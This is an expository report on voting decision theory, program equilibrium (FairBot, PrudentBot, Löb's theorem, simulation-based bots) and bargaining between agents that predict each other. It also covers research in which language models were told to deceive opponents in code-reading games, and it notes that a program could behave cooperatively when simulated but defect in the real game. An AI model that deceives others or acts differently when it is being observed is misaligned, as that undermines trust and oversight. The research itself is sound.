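P is the probability that a citizen's vote decides the election, B is the benefit to her if her candidate wins, and C is the cost of voting. In 1968, the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for a sense of civic duty.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites an estimate by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan that a voter in an American swing state has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the result is worth $10,000 to her, her vote is worth a tenth of a cent in expectation. But if she cares about everyone, and the result is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, her vote is worth $3,000 in expectation. The philosopher Zach Barnett defends voting by arguing that large stakes can sometimes make up for the small probability.

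This argument is much weaker in a state where one candidate is far ahead. Before the 2020 election, *The Economist* gave Joe Biden a more than 99 per cent chance of winning New Jersey, so one more vote there was extremely unlikely to change the result.

### What a cohort's votes are worth

Arbital considers an election with a million votes and a result worth $1 billion, won by 3 per cent, or 30,000 votes. The causal calculation implies that no individual voter made any difference, but that if the margin had been a single vote, each of about half a million voters would have made a $1 billion difference.

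Now suppose that 50,000 of the winner's supporters all voted for the same reason. If that reasoning had led them to stay home, their candidate would have lost by 20,000 votes, so together they gained the whole $1 billion, or $20,000 per member. If voting cost each of them $50 in time and travel, their total cost was $2.5 million.

The cohort calculation still produces overlapping claims to credit. The winner had 515,000 votes, enough for ten cohorts of this size, and each cohort made the same billion-dollar difference. Their contributions therefore can't be added together. Each cohort can still use the calculation to decide whether to vote, because it compares the cohort's own turnout with its own abstention while holding the others fixed.

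Suppose that without the cohort's votes, their candidate is equally likely to finish anywhere from 100,000 votes ahead to 100,000 behind. A cohort of k people then has about a k in 200,000 chance of deciding the result. If the $1 billion is spread evenly over a million people, the expected gains are as follows:

| People who decide alike | Chance that they decide the election | Expected gain to one member personally | Expected gain to everyone, per cohort member |
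|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | $0.005 | $5,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | $5 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | 5% | $50 | $5,000 |
| 50,000 | 25% | $250 | $5,000 |

A selfish voter compares her own expected gain with her own $50 cost, so she should vote if more than 10,000 people decide with her. A voter who cares equally about everyone must also count the costs to the people who decide with her. She compares a $5,000 expected gain with a $50 cost for each of them, however many there are, so she would reach the same answer by considering only her own vote.

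In this example, LDT changes the answer for the selfish voter but not for the altruistic one. It can also change the altruist's answer if she is confident about the margin. If she is sure that her candidate will be 20,000 votes behind without the cohort, neither one more vote nor 15,000 more would change the result, but 50,000 more would.

Counting everyone's benefits but only one's own costs can give the wrong answer. Suppose the result is worth only $5 million to everyone combined. A cohort of 50,000 still has a 25 per cent chance of deciding it, so the expected benefit is $1.25 million. That exceeds one voter's $50 cost but is only half of the $2.5 million the cohort spends. In *'Rationality' of voting in elections*, Yudkowsky therefore compares the cost of the whole cohort voting with the consequences.

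### Evidence about how voters reason

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), the psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky report two experiments on whether people choose actions that are signs of a good outcome but do not cause it. In the first, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of graduate students' notes on the study, the researchers told them between the two trials that people with a certain type of heart live longer. Half were told that people with this type of heart tolerate cold better after exercise, and half that they tolerate it worse. Almost all the participants then changed how long they kept their arm in the water, in the direction that suggested a healthy heart.

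In the second experiment, participants imagined supporting one of two parties in an election. Each party had 4 million supporters, and there were 4 million independents. One group read that the parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates and the independents would decide the result. The other group read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout would win. People in the second group were more willing to vote, and more of them thought their decision would affect whether other supporters voted.

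A single vote was very unlikely to decide the election in either version, so the difference probably came from thinking about the other supporters. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion. Although it is certainly a mistake to think that voting by secret ballot causes strangers to vote, it may be reasonable to treat one's own decision as evidence about them. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* cites research in which people estimated the popularity of a response more accurately after considering how they would respond.

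The cold-water experiment suggests that people go further than LDT would recommend. An LDT agent would see nothing to gain by changing how long she kept her arm in the water, for the same reason that she would smoke in the smoking lesion problem. According to the Wikisum notes, the voting experiment has a different weakness, because people may not behave in a real election as they say they would in a hypothetical one.

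In 1991, the political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed an explanation of voter turnout based on EDT. As Wikisum's *Grafstein* summarises it, a voter's decision is evidence of how people like her will decide, and together they are numerous enough to affect the result. Grafstein compares this to trying to intercept a colleague with nearly identical preferences on his way to work, where the best guess is the route you would take yourself. His formal model predicts turnout close to the levels seen in real elections.

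One objection in the notes is that this method works only if you consult your actual preferences. If you force yourself to take a route you dislike, your colleague will not switch too. Similarly, a person who wants to stay at home but votes anyway has no reason to think other reluctant voters will do the same. Grafstein acknowledged that someone could act out of character and break the correlation, but denied that a rational agent could expect to do so.

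An LDT agent who is reluctant to vote could reply that the relevant reasoning includes the step that overcomes her reluctance. If the thought that people like her must turn out or lose also gets other reluctant people to the polls, their decisions are still linked. But few others share that step if she votes only because of an argument in decision theory. Yudkowsky says there may be too few such voters to matter. More favourably, he suggests that ordinary voters may already reason roughly this way, and that LDT only removes a theoretical objection to joining them.

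### Uncertain cohorts and correlated opponents

In the example above, a selfish voter's decision depends on whether her cohort is larger than 10,000, but nobody has a method for measuring a cohort's size. Yudkowsky leaves open how to reason about people whose procedures are similar but not identical, and whose costs of voting differ. He also thinks EDT will probably give a lower estimate of a vote's impact than LDT. A person who has seen past turnout figures, or watched friends vote, already knows much of what she could have learned from her own decision.

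*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* replies that knowing more about other voters can make one's own choice more informative, for example when a poll shows that they are weighing the same considerations. Knowing how many people will vote leaves less to learn from one's own decision, but knowing why they vote may show that their decisions are linked to one's own.

The same considerations may also lead opponents to vote. A proposal for higher taxes could motivate its supporters and its critics equally, leaving the margin unchanged. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* considers it unlikely that the two groups would cancel out exactly, but acknowledges that political polarisation may strengthen the correlation between them.

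The selfish voter's case for voting can fail even if the two groups do not cancel out exactly. If her reasoning brings out 50,000 supporters and 45,000 opponents, the net gain is 5,000 votes. In the earlier example, that reduces her expected personal gain from $250 to $25, which is less than the cost of voting. If her reasoning brings out more opponents than supporters, she should stay at home even if voting costs her nothing.

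This is a particular problem if, as Yudkowsky suggests, a voter shares her decision to vote with a broad group and her choice of candidate with a narrower one. The broad group may include many people on each side. To estimate the effect of voting, she needs to know how many more of her candidate's supporters than opponents share her reasons for turning out, which is harder to judge than how many people resemble her.

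EDT can recommend voting for the worse candidate. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* imagines an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random but has always picked the loser, so her voting for the worse candidate is evidence that the better one will win. The paper accepts this implication but notes that most people cannot be in her position, because it is impossible for most people's choices to be negatively correlated with most other people's. An LDT agent in her place would ignore the record unless she thought her reasoning and the result were connected.

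### Duty, expression and other explanations of turnout

High turnout alone does not show that people think about cohorts, because a large enough duty term in the standard calculation can account for any level of turnout. *Voting and Causal Responsibility* (2014) describes an expressive account, in which personal interest matters less in voting than in buying things because a vote is so unlikely to affect the voter's own interests. People may also overestimate that chance, as *Projecting Confidence* notes that they tend to give too much weight to rare but striking events.

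Other explanations still assume that people vote to influence the result. In *The Paradox of Not Voting*, citizens follow the rule of minimax regret, choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. They vote because they would regret failing to break a tie much more than wasting a trip to the polls. *A Theory of Voter Turnout* (Myatt 2015) shows that turnout can be substantial even if voters care only about the result, provided they are uncertain how popular the candidates are. This uncertainty makes a close result more plausible, much as in the table above, and the model does not require voters' decisions to be linked.

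A duty to help one's party when it needs votes would explain Quattrone and Tversky's result, and so would loyalty to a group. A fixed sense of duty would not, because it would make people equally willing to vote in both versions of the election. *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout*, a survey of the field, concludes that models with social groups and learning do better than the purely instrumental model, but group influence can work through ordinary causes such as social pressure.

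LDT's advice about voting could be right even if few voters reason this way, since it concerns what a person should do. But other voters' motives affect how many of them she can count in her cohort of similar reasoners. People who vote from duty, whatever consequences they expect, are like the players in Hofstadter's game who cooperate regardless. Their votes affect the result, but someone who decides by weighing the burdens and consequences of voting cannot assume that they would have stayed home if she had.

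## Cooperation by proof and by simulation

McAfee's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects against many programs that would have cooperated with it. A better test would depend on what the other program does. A program could run the other program and copy its move. But if both players submit a program like this, each run starts another run, and neither program ever produces a move.

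*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this by having a program prove something about its opponent instead of running it. The paper's program FairBot reads the opponent's code and searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can express statements about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number.

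If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, no program can get more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, against an unexploitable program, so any two unexploitable programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium.

When FairBot plays against FairBot, both cooperate. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first and both must defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and none gave the right answer for a valid reason.

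### Löb's theorem and the two FairBots

The explanation is a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let □P stand for "there is a proof of P in the system", where the system is Peano Arithmetic or something stronger. The theorem is:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove □P → P, meaning that P is true if it is provable, then it can prove P itself. The system can therefore prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. When P is a contradiction, the theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

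The proof uses a self-referring sentence L, built much like a quine, that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can verify that proof, so it also proves "L is provable". Combining this with L gives a proof of P. Therefore □L → □P.
2. By assumption, □P → P. Therefore □L → P.
3. "□L → P" is equivalent to L, so the system has now proved L, and □L is true.
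4. P follows from steps 2 and 3.

The system can carry out each of these steps itself, so it proves P.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. By the definition of FairBot, □A → B and □B → A.
2. A proof of "A and B" provides a proof of A and a proof of B. By step 1, both programs then cooperate. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
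3. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Each FairBot's search therefore finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

FairBot checks possible proofs one after another instead of running its opponent, so there is no infinite regress. The search eventually reaches the argument above because that argument is finite. The argument depends only on the rule each program follows, so the two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. They can even use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough for the argument.

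The argument does not depend on cooperation being the better outcome. In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. A program could instead defect if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program would defect against each other and get 2 each. The programmer has to decide which outcome the program should try to prove.

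Some programs can cooperate without Löb's theorem. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes one that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". When it faces a copy of itself, both halves of that statement are the same claim, so the proof is immediate.

### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and gets 3 when it could have had 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault. They anticipate the objection that a program ought to repay trust, and reply that many things behave like CooperateBot without being owed anything. For example, a cold virus could mutate and make its host much sicker but usually doesn't, and nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting her friends.

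Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test. The second proof may use an additional axiom, that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which PrudentBot needs to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not lead to a contradiction, which Peano Arithmetic itself cannot prove.

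The table shows what the program in each row gets against the program in each column, using the payoffs in this report's Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs, but to do so it has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that a program cannot cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot if its choice depends only on what it can prove about its opponent's move against it. Both opponents provably cooperate with such a program, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

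No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues think such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they did not find a satisfactory definition of optimality that excludes them.

### Proof searches of limited length

FairBot as defined above may never produce a move, because a search through all possible proofs never ends if no proof exists. A practical version has to stop searching at some maximum proof length and defect if it has found nothing. If that maximum is too low, two such FairBots both defect, because neither finds a proof within the limit.

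Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, measured in characters. It implies that two FairBots with limited searches cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. The result also covers other programs, provided that finding a short enough proof of the opponent's cooperation is sufficient for them to cooperate. It has three main requirements:

- The proof system must be able to describe its own proofs without making them too much longer. Critch expects the length to grow only in proportion in systems designed for easy checking, which is well within what the theorem allows.
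- A program must search further when its opponent's code is longer. If descriptions grow in proportion, this extra allowance has to grow slightly faster than the length of the code.
- Both search limits must be above some threshold. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value.

Checking every text up to the limit would be impractical unless the limit is very low, because the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. The theorem therefore shows that limited programs can cooperate in this way, but not that the computation would be practical. Oesterheld and Filan both interpret the proofs more loosely, as a model of agents with well-founded beliefs about each other. Filan adds that it is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

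Critch also considers two FairBots that run on separate computers and print their moves at the same time. Neither move affects the other, so a causal decision theorist might say that each FairBot would do better to print "defect". Critch replies that this better outcome is not available, because no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. As with McAfee's program, a causal decision theorist can accept this when choosing which program to submit. But if the program itself is the agent and chooses after the other player has read its code, the same dispute arises as in Newcomb's problem.

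### Cooperation by simulation

As Cooper and colleagues note, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network, though it may still be easy to run one. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a small change that stops two programs that simulate each other from running forever. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has a small probability ε of cooperating immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

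When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each program in this chain has a probability ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 1/ε programs. If ε is 0.1, that is ten programs, and the chance of more than fifty is about 0.5 per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate, even if they use different values of ε.

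To see whether an opponent could do better by defecting, suppose it cooperates with probability c. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability

p = ε + (1 − ε)c

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 2 whatever the other does, and the other's cooperation is worth 3 to her. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

2 − 2c + 3p = 2 + 3ε + (1 − 3ε)c

The opponent's payoff increases with c if ε is below one third, so its best choice is always to cooperate. It then gets 3, whereas a program that always defects gets 2 + 3ε, or 2.3 if ε is 0.1. If ε is 0.4, always defecting gets 3.2, so the two simulating programs are no longer an equilibrium.

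The calculation assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in a simulated game as in the real one. A program that could tell the difference would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the actual game.

Unlike FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, which reduces its expected payoff from 2 to 2 − 2ε. A smaller ε reduces this loss but requires longer simulations. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot.

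FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot can cooperate with each other too. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. So if the statement that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate were provable, it would be true, and by Löb's theorem this means it is provable.

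Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The chain of simulations replaces the earlier rounds. More generally, he shows how to turn strategies for a repeated two-player game into programs for a game played once. But these programs respond only to the opponent's latest simulated move, which limits the equilibria they can reach.

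### More players and longer histories

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents can start two new simulations each time it runs. Each simulation leads to 2(1 − ε) others on average. If ε is below one half, this average is more than one, so the number of simulations tends to grow and the program may never finish.

Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, solves this problem but can leave a program unable to tell whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can discourage defection only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected only because it simulated player 3 and saw player 3 defect. Punishing player 2 would then reward player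 3, who defected first.

Cooper and colleagues' programs instead simulate a complete history of play. Each program receives a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates every player at each earlier step and responds to everything they did. The simulated programs receive shortened lists with lower counts, so the process ends with probability 1. The expected running time can still be infinite if the programs repeat the same simulations, but it is finite if they store and reuse the results.

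The equilibria these programs can reach depend on whether they all see the same random numbers. If they do, they can reach any payoffs that are possible in the original game, including those that require coordinated random choices, provided that every player gets strictly more than her threat value. This result holds for any number of players and is nearly the same as Tennenholtz's folk theorem, except that the programs do not depend on matching text.

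Some of these equilibria are no longer possible if each program has its own random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who tries to run off with more can get 14. But if both of the others hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. The others can also retaliate by trying to run off with the gold.

Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using one random draw for both its actual move and its moves in the simulated history. The other two pirates simulate it separately, with different random numbers. Each detects the defection with probability 3/4, so both detect it with probability only 9/16. However they punish pirate 1, it expects at least 10.65 gold pieces, more than it would get by cooperating. With shared random numbers, the other two would always see the same history and could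 punish pirate 1 together.

Cooper and colleagues also prove that, without shared randomness, no simulation-based program of the general type they define can reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. They leave open exactly which equilibria are possible.

An important exception is games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In these games, private random numbers are enough to reach any payoffs strictly above the threat values that independent choices can produce. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is one of these games, since each player loses 2 by cooperating and gains 3 if the other cooperates. The Ultimatum Game is not, because an offer's value depends on whether the Responder accepts it.

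### Tests with language models and learning agents

Programs written for these games do not always use proofs or simulations. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalls a tournament held around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

Large language models can now write such programs and analyse their opponents' code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behaviour. They asked the models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from a public library, would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent the models from relying on names and comments, they also tested versions without comments or class names, and versions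 with every name replaced by a meaningless string.

| Model and prompting | Original code | Class names and comments removed | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, answering directly | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

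The models were still fairly accurate without meaningful names, which suggests that they followed the logic of the code. They were less accurate on programs that choose at random. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher. The task is easier than FairBot's, because the opponent was fixed and did not read anyone's code.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi K2 write programs for both players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game, where players on a grid can collect their own coins or take each other's. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run and ten rounds per stage. Before writing a new program, each player could read its opponent's previous one. The programs could also read each other's current code when they ran.

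Some players were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Those told to deceive made the most attempts to exploit their opponents, and only they used feints, but they did not score substantially more than the players they faced. Those told to avoid deception relied mainly on countermeasures and used direct imitation more than the other groups did.

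The experiment shows that a language model can write programs that respond to an opponent's code. But the players also met repeatedly, and in a repeated game a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading the opponent's code. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to reading code.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used a language model to improve each player's code in turn while holding the other's fixed. The model reads the opponent's program and revises the player's own, guided by scores from trial games and by tests that check whether the code runs. Lin and colleagues report that the method solved several standard coordination games and a grid task in which agents must work together to collect food. These tasks mostly reward players for acting together, so they are a weak test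 of what happens when interests conflict.

Most machine-learning systems are not short readable programs but large sets of numerical parameters. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, model players whose behaviour depends directly on each other's parameters. In their simplest case, each player i chooses a number θᵢ, and the probability that she cooperates is

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

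Here θⱼ is the other player's number, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly a player responds to the other's number relative to her own. Each player repeatedly adjusts her number in whichever direction increases her own payoff.

Suppose the players start near the point where each cooperates half the time. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. In games where R + T is greater than P + S, the players initially move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

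γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma, γ* is (5 + 2 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 5 − 2 − 0), or two thirds. The same threshold applies to the ε-grounded FairBot, which copies its opponent with probability 1 − ε. Cooperating with it is worthwhile if that probability is above two thirds. In both cases, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 3, so cooperating more is worthwhile only if it increases the other player's cooperation by at least two thirds as much.

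Todorov and colleagues simulated four standard games, averaging over 20 random seeds, and found that players switched to cooperation close to the predicted thresholds. They also tested players whose response to each other depended partly on a small neural network. When the players learned how strongly to respond, they reached high payoffs if that strength started above the threshold, but did not reliably learn to cooperate if it started at zero.

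In the simplest model, γ is fixed, so a player cannot decide to ignore the other's number. The results show that selfish players can learn to cooperate if their behaviour is already closely linked, but the failures when the starting response is zero suggest they may not create the link themselves. Todorov and colleagues also assume that the players have full access to each other's parameters, and consider only symmetric two-player games.

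### Choosing which agreement to look for

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is easy to decide what FairBot should try to prove, because the game is symmetric and mutual cooperation is the obvious alternative to mutual defection. But programs can also sustain the uneven outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Cooper and colleagues' result for games with separate contributions implies that simulation-based programs can reach every uneven outcome in which both players get more than 2.

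When two players divide $10, their interests conflict over which split their programs should look for. A player could submit a program that agrees to an even split if it can prove that the other program agrees to the same split, and otherwise makes no deal. Two such programs would reach a deal, by the same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate. But the argument works equally well for any other split. If the two programs look for different splits, neither can find the proof it needs, and both players get nothing, as they did with programs that compare texts.

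Barasz and colleagues recognised this limit. They note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but provide no way to solve it. They also expect the problem to be harder with more players. Two agents who can read each other's code might easily agree to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is harder to imagine three agreeing on how to divide a prize they get only if a majority accepts the same split.

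## How agents that predict each other divide the money

Programs that look for a deal by proof or simulation still need a way to select which deal to look for. In the Ultimatum Game, the answer is fairly clear when only one player chooses a policy with the other's predictions in mind, because that player can take nearly everything. The table shows the offers Yudkowsky expects when both players know each other's decision procedures. EDT players act like CDT players here.

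| Proposer | Responder | Offer to the Responder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | $1 |
| LDT | CDT | $1 |
| CDT | Updateless LDT | $9 |
| LDT | LDT | No formally derived answer |

### Three easy pairings and a hard one

A proof-searching program related to FairBot can find the LDT player's best move in both mixed pairings. It starts with the highest possible payoff and works down, searching at each amount for a proof that one of its outputs would earn that much. It returns the first such output it finds. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines proof-searching programs for games with any number of players and actions, provided that each program is told which position it is playing.

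Suppose the program is the Proposer and faces a CDT Responder, whose code accepts any positive amount. The program can get $10 only by offering $0, so if the Responder refuses $0, the program cannot prove that any offer earns it $10. It then looks for a proof that it can get $9. It can prove that offering $1 earns it $9, so it offers $1.

When the program is the Responder and faces a CDT Proposer, it outputs a policy that covers every offer. No policy earns it $10 if the Proposer won't make an offer that leaves him with nothing. But the program can prove that the policy "refuse anything below $9" earns $9. The Proposer simulates the program's answer to every offer from $1 to $9, finds that it accepts only $9, and so offers $9 and keeps $1.

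The $9 result depends on how sure the Proposer is about whom he faces. Suppose he thinks there is a probability r that the Responder refuses anything below $9, and that otherwise she accepts any positive offer. Offering $1 earns him $9 × (1 − r) on average, and offering $9 earns him $1 for certain, so he offers $9 only if r is above 8/9. If r is one half, the most an LDT Responder can hold out for in whole dollars is $5. Meeting that demand leaves him $5, more than the $4.50 he expects from offering $1, but meeting a demand for $6 would leave him only $4.

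When both players use LDT, neither treats the other's policy as fixed. If a Proposer gives in to any Responder committed to getting $9, every Responder has a reason to make that commitment. Similarly, if a Responder gives in to any Proposer committed to offering $1, every Proposer has a reason to commit to that offer. Two proof-searching programs cannot both prove that they will get $9, since there is only $10 to divide, and their descriptions don't determine which should settle for less.

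Arbital acknowledges that nobody has proved a solution for two LDT players from first principles. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a later attempt to derive bargaining from general rules of reasoning, criticises the existing results on proof-searching programs for a related reason: people wrote those programs for particular games, so the results give little evidence of how a general reasoner would behave. Instead of a proof, LDT has an informal proposal by Yudkowsky, which assumes each player already has some idea of a fair division.

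### Accepting less if the other side also gets less

The proposal began with a principle from *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose two players who can read each other's code play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both cooperate in every round, they get (12, 12), with the row player's total first. If both defect in every round, they get (8, 8). The column player might instead offer to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that the row player cooperates in all four, which would give (9, 14).

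Yudkowsky thinks the row player should refuse (9, 14), even though refusing leaves the players with (8, 8), which is worse for both. If her code shows that she would accept (9, 14), column players have no reason to offer her (12, 12).

The row player would be too strict if she refused every deal except (12, 12), because the column player may honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose he thinks (11, 13) is fair and sees (12, 12) as an attempt to exploit him. (This example is simplified, since the payoffs don't quite allow (11, 13). Each point she gives up gains him at most two thirds of a point.) If she accepts (11, 13), she rewards players who adjust their ideas of fairness in their own favour. If both insist on the deal they think is fair, they get (8, 8).

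Yudkowsky's solution is to accept a deal such as (10, 11), which leaves both players better off than if bargaining failed. The row player can accept because the column player gets 11, less than the 12 he would have got by agreeing with her about what is fair, so he has gained nothing by holding a different view. He can accept because she gets 10, less than the 11 he considers her fair share. In general, a player may accept less than her fair share, but only if the other player also gets less than his. This principle also rules out giving in to blackmail.

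In practice, each player could prepare a list of deals that starts at her fair point and gets worse for both sides. Yudkowsky's example starts with (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). The list should stop well short of the no-deal outcome. If the two players' lists don't meet, bargaining fails.

Punishing an unfair offer works only if it leaves the other side worse off after accounting for its alternatives. Suppose a seller punishes an unfairly low offer for paperclips by selling only half as many at that price. If the buyer can get the other half from another seller on the same terms, he still gets all the paperclips for less than a fair price.

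### Giving each player what the other thinks fair

In the comments on the 2013 post, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong proposed a deal that is better for both players. Each player gets the amount the other considers fair for her. The column player thinks the row player should get 11, and the row player thinks the column player should get 12, so the result is (11, 12). Neither player can raise her own payoff by claiming a larger fair share, because her claim only determines what the other player gets.

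This is also the weakness of the proposal. The column player gets 12 whether he says that the row player deserves 11 or 9, so he can lower her payoff by two points without lowering his own. One commenter imagined "pirates", who care first about their own payoff but choose whatever is worst for the other player when two options give them the same payoff. Ordinary game theory has no rule for how a rational player breaks such ties, so a pirate is as rational as anyone else. Under Yudkowsky's principle, a pirate who understates the other player's fair share also lowers his own payoff, and even a very small loss is enough to deter him.

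Deterring a slightly spiteful player takes a larger penalty than deterring an indifferent one. But when the players honestly disagree, every increase in the penalty is a waste. The same commenter argued that the penalty could shrink towards zero between players who can fully inspect each other's decision procedures, and the result would then approach Armstrong's. The choice between the two proposals therefore depends on how much the players trust what they know about each other.

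Armstrong also pointed out that his deal usually falls short of the Pareto frontier, so the players could still bargain over a further improvement, for example by each moving their idea of fairness towards the middle. That second negotiation leaves room for blackmail, a weakness he thought every system had.

### Why liars prosper on the Pareto frontier

Armstrong proved in *In the Pareto world liars prosper* that procedures which always reach the frontier have a defect of their own, even though settling for less, as at (10, 11) or (11, 12), may seem wasteful. Yudkowsky was responding to this proof.

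The proof concerns any procedure that takes two players' declared utilities and selects an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes. Suppose the procedure has two properties:

- The result is always Pareto optimal according to the declared utilities.
- If the declared utilities are symmetric between the players, so is the result.

Then there is at least one situation in which a player gains by declaring false utilities while the other player is honest.

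To prove this, Armstrong constructed two situations that look identical after one player has lied. The table gives both players' utilities for five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | True utilities, situation 1 | Declared utilities, both situations | True utilities, situation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.95, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
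| D | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| E | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If everyone is honest, the procedure must select B in situation 1, where each player gets 0.95, and E in situation 2, where each gets 0.55. These are the only results that are both symmetric and Pareto optimal.

In situation 1, the second player lies about B. In situation 2, the first player lies about B and D. The procedure then receives the same declared utilities in both situations, so it must give the same result. Under these utilities, the frontier consists of lotteries between A and B and lotteries between B and C.

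1. If the result gives A any chance, the liar in situation 1 gains. He truly values A at 1 and B at 0.95, so he expects more than the 0.95 he would get by being honest.
2. If the result gives A no chance, it is B, C or a lottery between them. The liar in situation 2 truly values B at 0.6 and C at 1, so she expects at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

One of these must be true, so a player can gain by lying in at least one of the two situations. The lie works only if the liar knows the other player's preferences and the available outcomes, and the other player doesn't detect it. A commenter noted that economists already had similar results, such as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem about trade between a buyer and a seller.

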